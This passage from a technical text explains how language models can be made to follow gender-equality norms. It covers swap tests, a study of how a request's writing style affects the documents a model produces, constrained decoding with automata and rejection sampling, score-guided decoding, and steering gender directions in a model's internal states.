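A history of an all-male parliament cannot give women half the seats without inventing members. Google's Gemini made a similar error when it generated images of racially diverse Nazis, which Wang and colleagues mention as a sign of a wider problem. Neutral wording can also mislead. "The members voted to extend the franchise to all householders" leaves out that every member was a man and, perhaps, that female householders still had no vote. The UN's advice to make gender visible is more useful here, although it is meant for official communication, not history books. The author can still apply balanced portrayal in a limited way by describing the women who petitioned the parliament as carefully as the men who sat in it.

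Correct medical advice may depend on sex. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration had manufacturers cut the recommended starting dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women from 10 to 5 milligrams, because women clear the drug from their bodies more slowly. A model that ignores the patient's sex in order to pass a swap test could recommend too high a dose. The test remains useful if it compares the parts of an answer separately. The dose may change with the patient's sex, but the tone, the thoroughness and the assumption that the patient can follow an explanation should stay the same. A rule from Demir and colleagues supports this approach by requiring that a "dependent" label cite the specific content that should differ.

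The UN guide lists thanking "the ladies for making the room more beautiful" as discriminatory, which is fair for a speech by a staff member. When a manager says it in a novel, the line characterises him, and the next page may show what his colleagues think of him. As with the doctors in the novel set in an 1850 hospital, the question is whether the book endorses his view. Checking that requires reading well beyond the sentence, and readers may still disagree about an ironic narrator. Swapping genders doesn't answer the question either, because a female manager who says the same thing makes for a different story.

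Grammatical gender complicates both neutral wording and the swap test. In French, "the new nurse is competent" is "la nouvelle infirmière est compétente" for a woman and "le nouvel infirmier est compétent" for a man. Only "est" stays the same, so a word-by-word comparison would find a large difference between two equivalent sentences. Remedies designed for English may not work in other languages. According to CIOL's *inclusive language resources*, a collection by a British professional body for linguists, the UN produced its guides in six languages as semi-autonomous projects, each with remedies suited to the language. The UN also asks authors to tell translators the gender of any specific person in a text. Some originals don't specify gender, as in the Turkish "o bir doktor", for which Google's translation service has offered both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

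### Users who write differently

Equal service concerns the person who asks, who may never appear in the text. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied it with 427 real requests to a chatbot (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters). They had GPT-4 write two versions of each request. One used features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was direct and used neutral adjectives. For example, a request to improve a sailing instructor's cover letter became a plain order in the direct version and a suggestion that "maybe we could work together" on it in the other.

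Four older models then answered both versions. Requests in the language associated with women tended to produce plainer and less formal documents. On a scale of formality, GPT-4's emails averaged 60.2 after these requests and 63.1 after the direct ones, and its job applications averaged 66.0 and 67.7, respectively. The effects varied with the model and the document, and Gemma and Mistral showed no significant difference in the complexity of resignation letters. Van Koevering and Field say in their text that the difference in formality was significant for GPT-4's resignation letters, but their detailed results give a p-value of 0.239, which is far from statistically significant.

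The models did not simply copy the style of the request. Politeness markers were at least seven times as common in requests written in language associated with women, yet the resulting documents were no more polite. In a further experiment, Van Koevering and Field asked for the document to be signed with a typical man's or woman's name. The name had virtually no effect, but the writing style still did. A swap test that changed only the name would therefore have missed the effect of writing style.

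No single document in this study breaks a gender-equality principle. An email with a formality score of 60 is acceptable on its own, and the difference appears only when many users are compared. This difference resembles what the Council of Europe calls discrimination by proxy, because the style of a request looks neutral but correlates with gender.

It is less certain that the difference puts anyone at a disadvantage. Plain emails are often better than elaborate ones. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of documents, and it judged the writer of the "direct" document more competent in 25 pairs and the other writer in 11, with 67 ties. The models may also have responded partly to odd phrasing introduced by the rewriting, since human raters gave the requests with language associated with women 3.35 out of 5 for realism, against 4.33 for the direct ones. The study also did not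 compare requests written by actual women and men.

Users could have their requests rewritten in a more direct style, but Van Koevering and Field object that this would burden people who write less directly. They would prefer that developers train models to write for a document's audience rather than react to the style of the request. A cover letter would then have to suit the employer who reads it, however the applicant phrased the request.

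## Hard constraints and what a guarantee costs

The advice to write "humanity" instead of "mankind" is one of the few parts of a gender-equality principle that a program can check. A developer can keep "mankind" out of every output with constrained decoding, which blocks certain tokens while the model is writing. Anthropic uses the same technique to guarantee a format, according to its developer documentation, *Structured outputs*. Such guarantees take extra computing time or change the rest of the text in ways that are easy to miss.

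### From a rule to a list of valid tokens

The developer first turns the rule into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It begins in a start state, and each symbol of the text moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Some states are accepting, and a text satisfies the rule if the automaton is in an accepting state when the text ends. Suppose a text must contain the phrase "equal pay", and each word is one token. Three states are enough:

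| Current state | Next word is "equal" | Next word is "pay" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no part of the phrase | go to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 |
| 1: the last word was "equal" | stay in 1 | go to 2 | go to 0 |
| 2: the phrase has occurred (accepting) | stay in 2 | stay in 2 | stay in 2 |

To ban the phrase instead, the developer makes states 0 and 1 the accepting states. State 2 is then dead, because no path leads from it to an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) explains that the valid tokens in any state are those that lead to a state that is not dead. Under the ban, "pay" is therefore valid in state 0 but invalid in state 1.

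*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes constrained generation as a loop of three steps. A program looks up the tokens that are valid in the automaton's current state. It then sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a probability of zero and divides all the probability among the valid tokens. After the model draws a token, the program moves the automaton to its next state and repeats the loop.

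Tokens make this harder. A rule about "mankind" concerns letters, but a model may write the word as one token or as "man" followed by "kind", and a ban on the single token would miss the two-token version. Koo and colleagues build a second machine that converts tokens into letters and combine it with the automaton for the rule, so that the result covers every way of splitting a text into tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), which came with the open-source library Outlines, had already treated text generation as movement between the states of an automaton. Koo and colleagues' system prepares a rule about 7,000 times faster than the system in that paper. Computer code and data formats can nest brackets to any depth, which a machine with a fixed number of states can't track, so Koo and colleagues add a stack that records which brackets are still open.

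Blocking alone does not always produce valid text. A token counts as valid if some valid ending exists, however long, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested this on function calls, which are fixed-format requests to an outside program such as a weather service. With ordinary blocking and a limit of 128 tokens, about 95% of the outputs in JSON, a common data format, satisfied the rule. They then worked backwards from the limit to find which states could still lead to a valid ending within the remaining tokens, and blocked every token that led to any other state. This raised the figure to 100%. Generation took 1.10 times as long as without constraints, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary blocking.

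### Looking ahead with a simpler model

A text can satisfy a rule and still be bad. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A tool that only blocks tokens that would break the rule produced a text about a suspect's silhouette that ended "an heavily secured.in the park". The tool had forced the ending without first making words that lead naturally to it more likely. Their method, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

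Ctrl-G uses the Bayes formula from the calculation for "The nurse was", which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that C will hold if that token comes next. Ctrl-G can't compute this chance exactly from a large language model, because it would have to add up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. It instead estimates the chance with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model. At each position, this model is in one of h hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next hidden state.

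This short memory allows a program to calculate backwards from the end of the text. Let V(t, z, s) be the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule if, after t tokens, the hidden state is z and the automaton is in state s. At the end of the text, V is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 if it is not. At every earlier position,

V(t, z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(w | z′) × V(t+1, z′, s′)

The sum runs over all next hidden states z′ and next tokens w, and s′ is the automaton's state after token w. Ctrl-G multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by the estimates from V. A poor estimate can make the text less natural, but it cannot break the rule, because any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets an estimate of zero.

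Developers train the hidden Markov model once, on texts from the large model, and then need only a new automaton for each new rule. They can also combine rules by intersecting two automata, which gives an automaton that accepts only texts that satisfy both. For example, they could require a reference letter to include both a word for skill and a word for kindness. Larger automata need more computation, which grows in proportion to n × m × h² for a text of n tokens and an automaton with m transitions. Dang and colleagues, who combine hidden Markov models with automata in a similar way, found that generation took 3 to 10 times as long as it did without constraints, depending on h.

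Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on 800 passages from stories. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in it, in most cases with up to three required phrases, a word limit, or both. Ctrl-G, used with a seven-billion-parameter model, met these requirements every time. GPT-4, given the requirements in its prompt, met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human raters still preferred GPT-4's continuations, giving them an average of 4.40 out of 5, against 4.08 for Ctrl-G's. Ctrl-G's texts both met the requirements and scored above 3 in 92% of continuations and 79% of insertions, compared with 56% and 24% for GPT-4's. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably miss fewer of these requirements.

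### How blocking distorts the output

The problem with the sentence about the park is an extreme case of a general effect of blocking. Suppose a model writes two-word texts. The first word is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second word is "bad" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and otherwise "good". The rule bans "bad".

| Text | Base model | With "bad" blocked | Correct conditioning |
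|---|---|---|---|
| A good | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B good | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B bad | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In the base model, "B good" is nine times as likely as "A good", and correct conditioning preserves that ratio. Blocking "bad" makes the two equally likely, because it takes effect only when "bad" is about to appear, after the first word has been chosen.

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. For two valid texts s and s′,

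P_blocked(s) / P_blocked(s′) = P(s) / P(s′) × M(s′) / M(s)

Here M(s) is the product, over all steps of the text, of the total probability the model gave to valid tokens. M is 0.1 for "A good" and 0.9 for "B good", so blocking invalid tokens multiplies the probability of "A good" relative to "B good" by nine. Texts gain the most probability when the model was likely to break the rule while writing them.

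*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* expresses the same effect as a KL divergence. At each step, blocking invalid tokens adds the negative logarithm of the probability on valid tokens, and the paper calls the total a "projection tax". In the example, this total averages 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 1.20, whereas correct conditioning gives a divergence of only 0.69 from the original model.

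Suppose a model is banned from writing "mankind" and a user asks what Neil Armstrong said as he stepped onto the Moon. The model gets as far as "one giant leap for", cannot continue with "mankind", and probably writes "humanity", which misquotes him. Under correct conditioning, the model would rarely begin the quotation and would tend to paraphrase, because nearly every text that begins the quotation continues with "mankind".

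Some recent results make blocking look less harmful. Models often answer less accurately when they must use a strict format, but *Constrained Decoding* (2026) attributes this loss to asking for the format in the prompt, and *The Format Tax* (2026) finds only a small gap between blocked and unblocked generation under the same prompt. Both measured whether answers were right, but accuracy on questions with one correct answer is a poor guide to distortion, which concerns how often a model writes each valid text. For a principle about how texts portray women and men, these frequencies may matter more than any single text.

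### The ideal constrained distribution

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, define the distribution that a perfect method would reach. Let b(y) be 1 if the text y passes the check and 0 if it fails. The ideal constrained distribution g is

g(y) = a(y) × b(y) / Z, with Z = Σ a(y) × b(y)

Z is the acceptance rate, the probability that a text from the base model passes. In the example it is 0.05 + 0.45, or 0.5, and dividing by it gives the correct probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90.

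Of all distributions that contain only passing texts, g is the closest to the base model. For any such distribution p,

KL(p ‖ a) = KL(p ‖ g) − log Z

This follows from replacing a(y) with Z × g(y), which is allowed because p gives probability only to texts for which b(y) is 1. The last term is the same for every p, and KL(p ‖ g) reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals g.

Kim and colleagues point out that g preserves the relative probabilities of the texts that pass. If the base model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, so is g, provided both sentences pass. This is good for factual accuracy, but it can work against a gender-equality principle. If the base model is four times as likely to write "he runs the ward" as "she runs the ward", a ban on "mankind" allows both sentences, and g keeps the four-to-one ratio. A distorted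 distribution might happen to be fairer, but distortion would be a poor way to pursue fairness.

Rejection sampling, which checks each finished text and tries again if it fails, samples from g exactly. Each attempt produces a given passing text y with probability a(y), and dividing by Z, the chance that an attempt passes, gives g(y). The average number of attempts is 1/Z, which is two in the example. If one text in a hundred breaks the rule, the average is 1.01, so banning rare offensive words this way adds almost no computation. Requiring something rare can take many more attempts. Only 0.23% of the short texts that Kim and colleagues drew from Google's small model Gemma-2B contained the string "amazing", so guaranteeing that it appears would take about 435 attempts per text on average.

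### Making rejection cheaper

Two methods first published in 2025 reduce the waste. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies rejection to single tokens. Ordinary blocking has to check every token in the vocabulary, which may mean more than 100,000 checks per step. That is fast enough if an automaton supplies the answers in advance, but far too slow if each check means running a program on the text so far. The new method draws one token from the model's probabilities and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again. The resulting probabilities are the same as with blocking, and two or three checks are usually enough because the tokens with high probability tend to be valid. On a task of writing strings that match a complicated pattern, this took 0.13 seconds per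 string, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the whole vocabulary.

So far the method also has the same distortion as blocking. To correct it, Lipkin and colleagues estimate the probability on valid tokens at each step. They keep drawing until a second valid token turns up and then compute

(1 − r) / (n + 1)

where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number of tokens rejected altogether. After the word A in the example, this gives 1 with probability 0.01, 0.5 with probability 0.09, and 0.05 with probability 0.90. Single estimates are poor, but their average is 0.1, which is the true value.

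The estimates serve as weights in sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that develops several drafts side by side and regularly replaces drafts of low weight with copies of drafts of high weight. Drafts that begin with A have an average weight of 0.1 and those that begin with B have one of 0.9, so the proportions approach the correct ones as the number of drafts grows. With five drafts and models of eight billion parameters, the accuracies were as follows:

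| Task | No constraint | Blocking | Blocking with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% |
| Formal descriptions of a goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% |
| Strings that match a pattern | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The correction took roughly three to five times as long as blocking alone. It made no difference for patterns or in a further test on designing molecules, where the check never accepts a partial output that has no valid completion. The gain was largest for goal descriptions, but that check simulates a known correct plan to see whether the described goal fits. It therefore tests much of the answer itself, and few norms come with such an informative check.

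*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rejects whole texts but stores invalid openings in a tree and subtracts their probability from later attempts. Suppose the first attempt in the example is "A bad". Removing its probability of 0.45 leaves 0.55. The next attempt then has a 0.91 chance of passing, and the probability that it begins with A is only 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. Unlike blocking, this method adjusts the probability of the first word based on what may follow it.

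The program also records every other token that would have been invalid at each position, even when the text passes. Parys and colleagues illustrate this with sums such as "1+0+1". In their example, if the model writes "0++", storing only that opening removes a probability of 0.09 from later attempts, while storing all the invalid alternatives at each position removes more than 0.6. Every accepted text, including the first, is an exact sample from g, whereas sequential Monte Carlo only approaches g.

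To collect 100 valid molecules, the method needed an average of 183 attempts, compared with 793 for plain rejection. For a set of XML test files, it needed 440 attempts, while plain rejection did not reach 100 valid files within 2,000. On database queries, it averaged 1.11 attempts per query instead of 2.06. It also answered 57.8% of the queries correctly, compared with 52.5% for blocking with the same model and grammar, so distortion reduced accuracy here.

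The method does badly when failures have little in common. If a rule requires a particular word as the twentieth word, each failed text begins differently, and recording it rules out almost nothing else. For one kind of database test file, the method could not produce 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts. The savings also depend on sampling repeatedly from the same prompt, so a chatbot that gets a new prompt each time would start with an empty tree each time.

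### What training alone cannot reach

Rejection takes extra computation at every request, which developers could avoid by training the rule into the model once. If a developer sampled many texts, deleted those that contain "bad" and fine-tuned the model on the rest, the model would write "bad" less often but would not stop altogether. Softmax gives every token with a finite score some probability, so every text that the base model could write remains possible. Kim and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and DPO have the same limit when used without a check during generation. If training reduces a banned word to one text in a million, a service that writes ten million texts a day will still produce it in about ten of them.

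Blocking does produce zeros, but it misses g. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, no other model that writes one token at a time can match g either. Their theorem assumes that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The theorem is:

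*If P ≠ NP, there are a polynomial-time autoregressive model a and a polynomial-time check b such that no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the distribution g.*

An autoregressive model computes each token's probabilities from the text so far, as all the usual chatbots do. "Polynomial-time" here means that it does this in a polynomial number of steps.

The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)" is true when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false, but false when only x₂ is true. Checking given values is quick, but deciding whether any suitable values exist is as hard as any problem in NP.

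Let a be a model that can write every formula followed by every choice of values, and let b pass a text only if the values make the formula true. Then g contains only formulas that have a solution, each followed by one of its solutions. Suppose an autoregressive model matched g and could compute each token's probability in polynomial time. Multiplying the probabilities of a formula's tokens would give a positive number if the formula had a solution and zero otherwise. There is only one probability to compute per token, so this would decide 3SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

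The theorem proves that hard cases exist. Kim and colleagues designed this model and this check to prove it, and a ban on "mankind" is very different from that check. They write that they know of no way to match g exactly even for a ban on one token in an ordinary neural language model. They doubt that a way exists but have not proved that none does.

Simpler rules can be hard too with some models. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, consider the rule that a text must have an exact length. Their model first writes m random zeros and ones, which stand for the values of the variables in a logical formula. It ends the text there if the values make the formula true and otherwise adds another token. The probability that the text ends right after the values is therefore the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. Computing it means counting the solutions,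 which is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. The difficulty again comes from a model built around a logical formula. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) has a related result for the rule that a string of zeros and ones must have an even sum, and describes the obstacle as plausible in practice because models often behave unpredictably on long texts.

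Other cases are easy. If the rule prescribes how the text must begin, the model can continue from that beginning, and the result follows g. Older language models that look back only a fixed number of words combine exactly with an automaton. Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once, come close to this because they treat the positions as independent within each step. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that this independence lets a program sample exactly from a single step's predictions under an automaton.

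The theorem rules out only a fast model that gets every text right on the first attempt and produces texts with exactly the right frequencies. It still allows a close approximation, or sampling from g by repeated attempts.

### Training first, then rejecting

Kim and colleagues' own method, GUARD, accepts this limit and uses training only to make rejection cheaper. They train a second model, a′, to resemble g, and then draw from a′ until a text passes. The accepted texts have a distribution g′, and a second theorem relates it to the others:

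KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′)

Neither term on the right-hand side can be negative, so bringing a′ closer to g limits both the distortion in the accepted texts and the number of wasted attempts. Suppose training on the two-word example gives a model that begins with A 20% of the time and writes "bad" 10% of the time after either word. Its acceptance rate is 0.9, which contributes 0.105 to its divergence from g. The accepted texts begin with A 20% of the time instead of the ideal 10%, which contributes another 0.037, for a total of 0.142.

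Kim and colleagues compared three ways to obtain a′. The simplest is to ask for the wanted feature in the prompt. Another is to fine-tune on the base model's passing texts, but this wastes most of the sampled texts if few pass. The third, distributional policy gradient, samples texts from a′ itself during training and weights each passing text by g(y)/a′(y), giving more weight to texts that a′ produces too rarely. As a′ improves, more of its texts pass, leaving more to train on. This method worked best when the researchers first trained a′ on texts they had obtained by prompting.

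In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included "amazing". Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, so the average number of attempts fell from about 435 to 2.4. The accepted texts had a divergence of 0.633 from g. Kim and colleagues also tried a method that forces "amazing" in at the end if it has not already appeared, and its divergence was 6.06. Prompting also produced many texts that passed, but they were less varied than those from g, and "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning.

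In another experiment, GPT-2 continued stories that began badly, and the last sentence had to be happy. A story passed if a classifier scored that sentence above 0.98 for joy. The acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306, while stories produced by prompting turned cheerful too early. This experiment is closer to enforcing a stated principle, because no automaton can represent "a happy ending". GUARD can be used here because it works with any check that returns yes or no. However, Kim and colleagues drew up to 800,000 texts to train for the first experiment and 1.5 million for the second, and a new rule would require new training.

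### What the guarantee covers

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can still produce undesirable texts if b does not accurately capture the real requirement. Every accepted story is certain to have a joy score above 0.98, but a gloomy ending that happened to score that high would also be accepted.

For a norm, the check could be a classifier that labels texts as sexist or not. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, 500 of which are sexist, and the classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 2% of the others. It accepts 9,410 texts, 100 of which are sexist. The compliance rate measured by the classifier is 100%, but about one accepted text in 94 violates the norm. Retrying the rejected texts would not lower that share, because the 100 sexist texts have already passed. Even a perfect classifier could not ensure that half of all biographies are about women if it looks at one text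 at a time.

A list of banned words is a much cruder check, though it is the one automata handle best. It would pass "Leave the accounts to the men, and let the women see to the coffee," just as the search misses "Fathers babysit their children". Adding words to the list would not help, because a fair text may need any of the words in that sentence.

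## Soft attributes steered by a score or by the model's internal states

Soft attributes, such as sexism, politeness and toxicity, come in degrees. A list of banned words can't catch "Leave the accounts to the men, and let the women see to the coffee", but a classifier might give the sentence a high score for sexism. Developers can use such a score to adjust the next-token probabilities while the model is writing. They can also look for the attribute in the model's internal states and change those states.

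### Multiplying by a score

Let t be the text so far and w a possible next token. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(w | t, C) = p(w | t) × P(C | t, w) / P(C | t)

The denominator is the same for every w, so it cancels when a program divides the products by their sum. What remains is the form of Bayes' rule behind the calculation for "The nurse was". Score-guided decoding adds an exponent ω, the control strength:

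p(w | t, C) ∝ p(w | t) × P(C | t, w)^ω

At ω = 0 the base model is unchanged, and at ω = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Higher settings act as if several independent judges all had to approve each token. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that diffusion language models can use the same formula.

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that begins "The painting" and should be positive. The table below uses the paper's probabilities for "good" and "of", and the other inputs are invented.

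| Next word | Base probability | Chance that C will hold | ω = 1 | ω = 5 | ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.39 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| good | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

With ω at 1, the model will probably continue "The painting" with "of" or "is", either of which can lead to praise. With ω at 10, it will probably choose "good" as the next word.

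### PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

At every step, a program has to estimate the chance that C will hold for each of many candidate tokens. PPLM (2019) trained a small classifier on the model's internal states. At each step it computed the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the states would raise the classifier's score fastest. It then moved the states in that direction and recomputed the next-token probabilities. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports that this made generation about 40 times slower.

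GeDi (2021) replaced the gradient with two probabilities, one from a small language model conditioned on the attribute and one from a model conditioned on its opposite. If these models give the text including w the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and neither class is more common at the outset, then

P(C | t, w) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

The chances for "good" and "of" come from this formula. A positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and a negative model gives it 0.01, so the chance is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.909. Running each small model once gives the probabilities needed for every word in the vocabulary.

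DExperts (2021) used an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text, and multiplied by their ratio:

p(w | t, C) ∝ p(w | t) × ( p⁺(w | t) / p⁻(w | t) )^ω

The ratio is 10 for "good" and 0.6 for "of". An employer could apply this to reference letters by training the expert on fair letters and the anti-expert on stereotyped ones. The employer would still have to decide which letters are fair and which are stereotyped.

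### Scoring texts that do not exist yet

All three methods judge a text by its opening, although the condition concerns the finished text. Weng and colleagues argue that a classifier can only do this well if it implicitly predicts how the text will go on, which is hard to train. Their own method, TRACE, computes the average score over all possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. Like Ctrl-G, it does so with a hidden Markov model trained once to imitate the large model. The calculation also runs backwards from the end of the text, but a score takes the place of the automaton:

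P(C | x₁ … xₙ) = s(x₁) × s(x₂) × … × s(xₙ)

Each token has a fixed weight s between 0 and 1. A toxic word with a weight of 0.1 cuts the score of any text that contains it to a tenth.

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on prompts from a standard collection for measuring toxicity. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. With GPT-2 Large, TRACE lowered the average of these scores from 0.385 to 0.187, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. Preference optimisation did slightly better on toxicity, at 0.180, but made the texts less varied. TRACE took 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation, and fitting the weights for a new attribute took about ten seconds.

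Multiplying the weights of single tokens works for toxicity because much of it comes from particular words. The method cannot ensure that a text portrays men and women as equally competent. "While he leads the project, she takes the minutes" and "While she leads the project, he takes the minutes" contain the same words, so they get the same score.

Other successors still use a neural network to score the text. The decoding survey by Wang and colleagues describes reward-augmented decoding, in which a reward model adjusts the token probabilities, and CriticControl, which trains its scoring network by reinforcement learning. These networks can take word order into account, but they must run during generation and need suitable training data.

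### Attribute collapse

Above a critical control strength, fluency drops suddenly and the text becomes unusable, as in "The painting good". Zhong and colleagues call this attribute collapse. It happens because words that express the attribute are much more probable than grammatical words such as "of", and a large exponent greatly widens this gap. In their tests on positive and negative continuations, GeDi produced the right sentiment 94% of the time, but its texts had a perplexity of 170.

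Their remedy, Air-Decoding, replaces each probability p in the two attribute models with −1/ln(p) before applying GeDi's formula. This preserves the words' ranking but brings their values closer together. For "good", 0.1 becomes 0.434 and 0.01 becomes 0.217, so the chance falls from 0.909 to 0.667. For "of", it rises from 0.375 to 0.460. If "is" stays at 0.5, the probabilities at ω = 10 are 0.22 for "good", 0.47 for "is" and 0.31 for "of", and the sentence can continue normally.

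With this change, GPT-2 Medium reached 97% accuracy at a perplexity of 27. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 200 most likely next tokens before and after control. The share of tokens favoured after control that were also favoured by both the base model and the attribute models rose from about 1% without the change to about 10% with it, so the program had more words to choose from that suited both the sentence and the sentiment.

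Zhong and colleagues do not establish why the remedy works so well. It works partly because the same ω now has a weaker effect. In the example, doubling ω to 20 brings "good" back to 0.86, yet in their experiments texts stayed fluent with ω as high as 140. *ECO Decoding* (2025) instead varies the control strength from token to token, using entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread.

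### Comparing continuations for different groups

Counterfactually aware decoding needs no classifier for sexism. Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, compare what the model would write about different groups. Given "The woman at the hospital works as a", their program finds "woman" in a word list, replaces it with "man" and has the model compute the next-token probabilities for both versions. Let Δ be a token's probability in the original version minus its probability in the swapped one. The program multiplies the original probability by

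1 + tanh(−λΔ)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so this factor lies between 0 and 2. It lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely for the woman and raises the probability of those that are more likely for the man. The program then averages the adjusted and original probabilities, with weights of 99% and 1%. When there are several swapped versions, it takes a weighted average.

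The formula does not guarantee equality. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.010 after "woman" and 0.002 after "man". With λ at 1,000, which Banerjee and colleagues use, the factor is almost 0 after "woman" and almost 2 after "man". Before the final rescaling, "nurse" ends up at 0.0001 after "woman" and 0.004 after "man", which reverses the stereotype. With λ at 100, the two values would be nearly equal, at 0.0034 and 0.0033. The right λ therefore depends on the size of the gap, which differs from word to word.

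Something similar may have happened in one of their tests. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and a model with no preference scores 50%. On gender, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 63% of pairs before the adjustment and 44% after it. But on StereoSet, a test with a similar measure, its gender score fell from 69% to 59%, still on the stereotyped side. After the adjustment, Pythia also preferred sensible words to unrelated ones 85% of the time, down from 93%.

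Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their gender lists cover only men and women. The method also assumes that the continuations for both should be alike, so after "In 1900, British women", it would raise the probability of words that are true only of men.

### Shifting or removing a direction

Activation steering usually assumes that an attribute corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal states. To find a gender direction, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the vector for the female word from the vector for the male word in five pairs, such as "he" and "she", and averages the differences. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) instead trains a linear classifier to separate male from female Dutch words and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. For attributes of whole texts, researchers often subtract the average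 state on texts without the attribute from the average state on texts with it.

Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, and h a state. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. A program can shift the state or remove part of it:

h + αv, or h − β(h·v)v

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (2, 1), so that h·v is 2. Shifting h with α at −3 gives (0.2, −1.4), whose dot product with v is negative, at −1. Removal with β at 1 instead gives (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. A β of 0.5 would only halve the original dot product, to 1.

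Removing one direction may leave gender predictable from others. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the states, removes the direction of the classifier's weights, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It stops when no linear classifier does better than guessing, though a nonlinear one still may.

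A model can also switch pronouns while its internal states still reveal the original gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B by shifting the states towards the other gender and then training new classifiers to detect the original one.

| Intervention | Target gender more likely in next token | Original gender detected | Profession detected |
|---|---|---|---|
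| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Adding a direction | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| New nonlinear method | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Adding a direction changed the pronouns in most cases but made the original gender easier to detect. A later part of the model could still use that information, for instance to choose adjectives. The new method removed more of the gender information but also some information about the person's profession.

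### Setting individual neurons

Other methods work on neurons, the individual units whose activity makes up the internal states. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, ranked GPT-2's neurons by how well their activity predicted whether a sentence contained a concept such as "woman". While the model wrote, they fixed the highest-ranked neurons at their average activity for sentences with that concept. They fixed more neurons until "she" and "her" became as likely as "he" and "his", and called the number needed the parity point.

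Across 1,037 sentence openings about occupations, the median number of neurons needed to reach parity was about 15 for "woman" and 4 for "man". For "woman", the texts had a median perplexity of 69.5 at parity, compared with 85.4 for FUDGE, which multiplies the model's token probabilities by a classifier's score. Occupations with a stronger original bias took more neurons, and openings about nurses were among the hardest to balance, so no single number of neurons works for every occupation. Fixing too many neurons also ruins the text. With 200 fixed for "bird", a story that began "Once upon a time" ended by repeating the word "bird".

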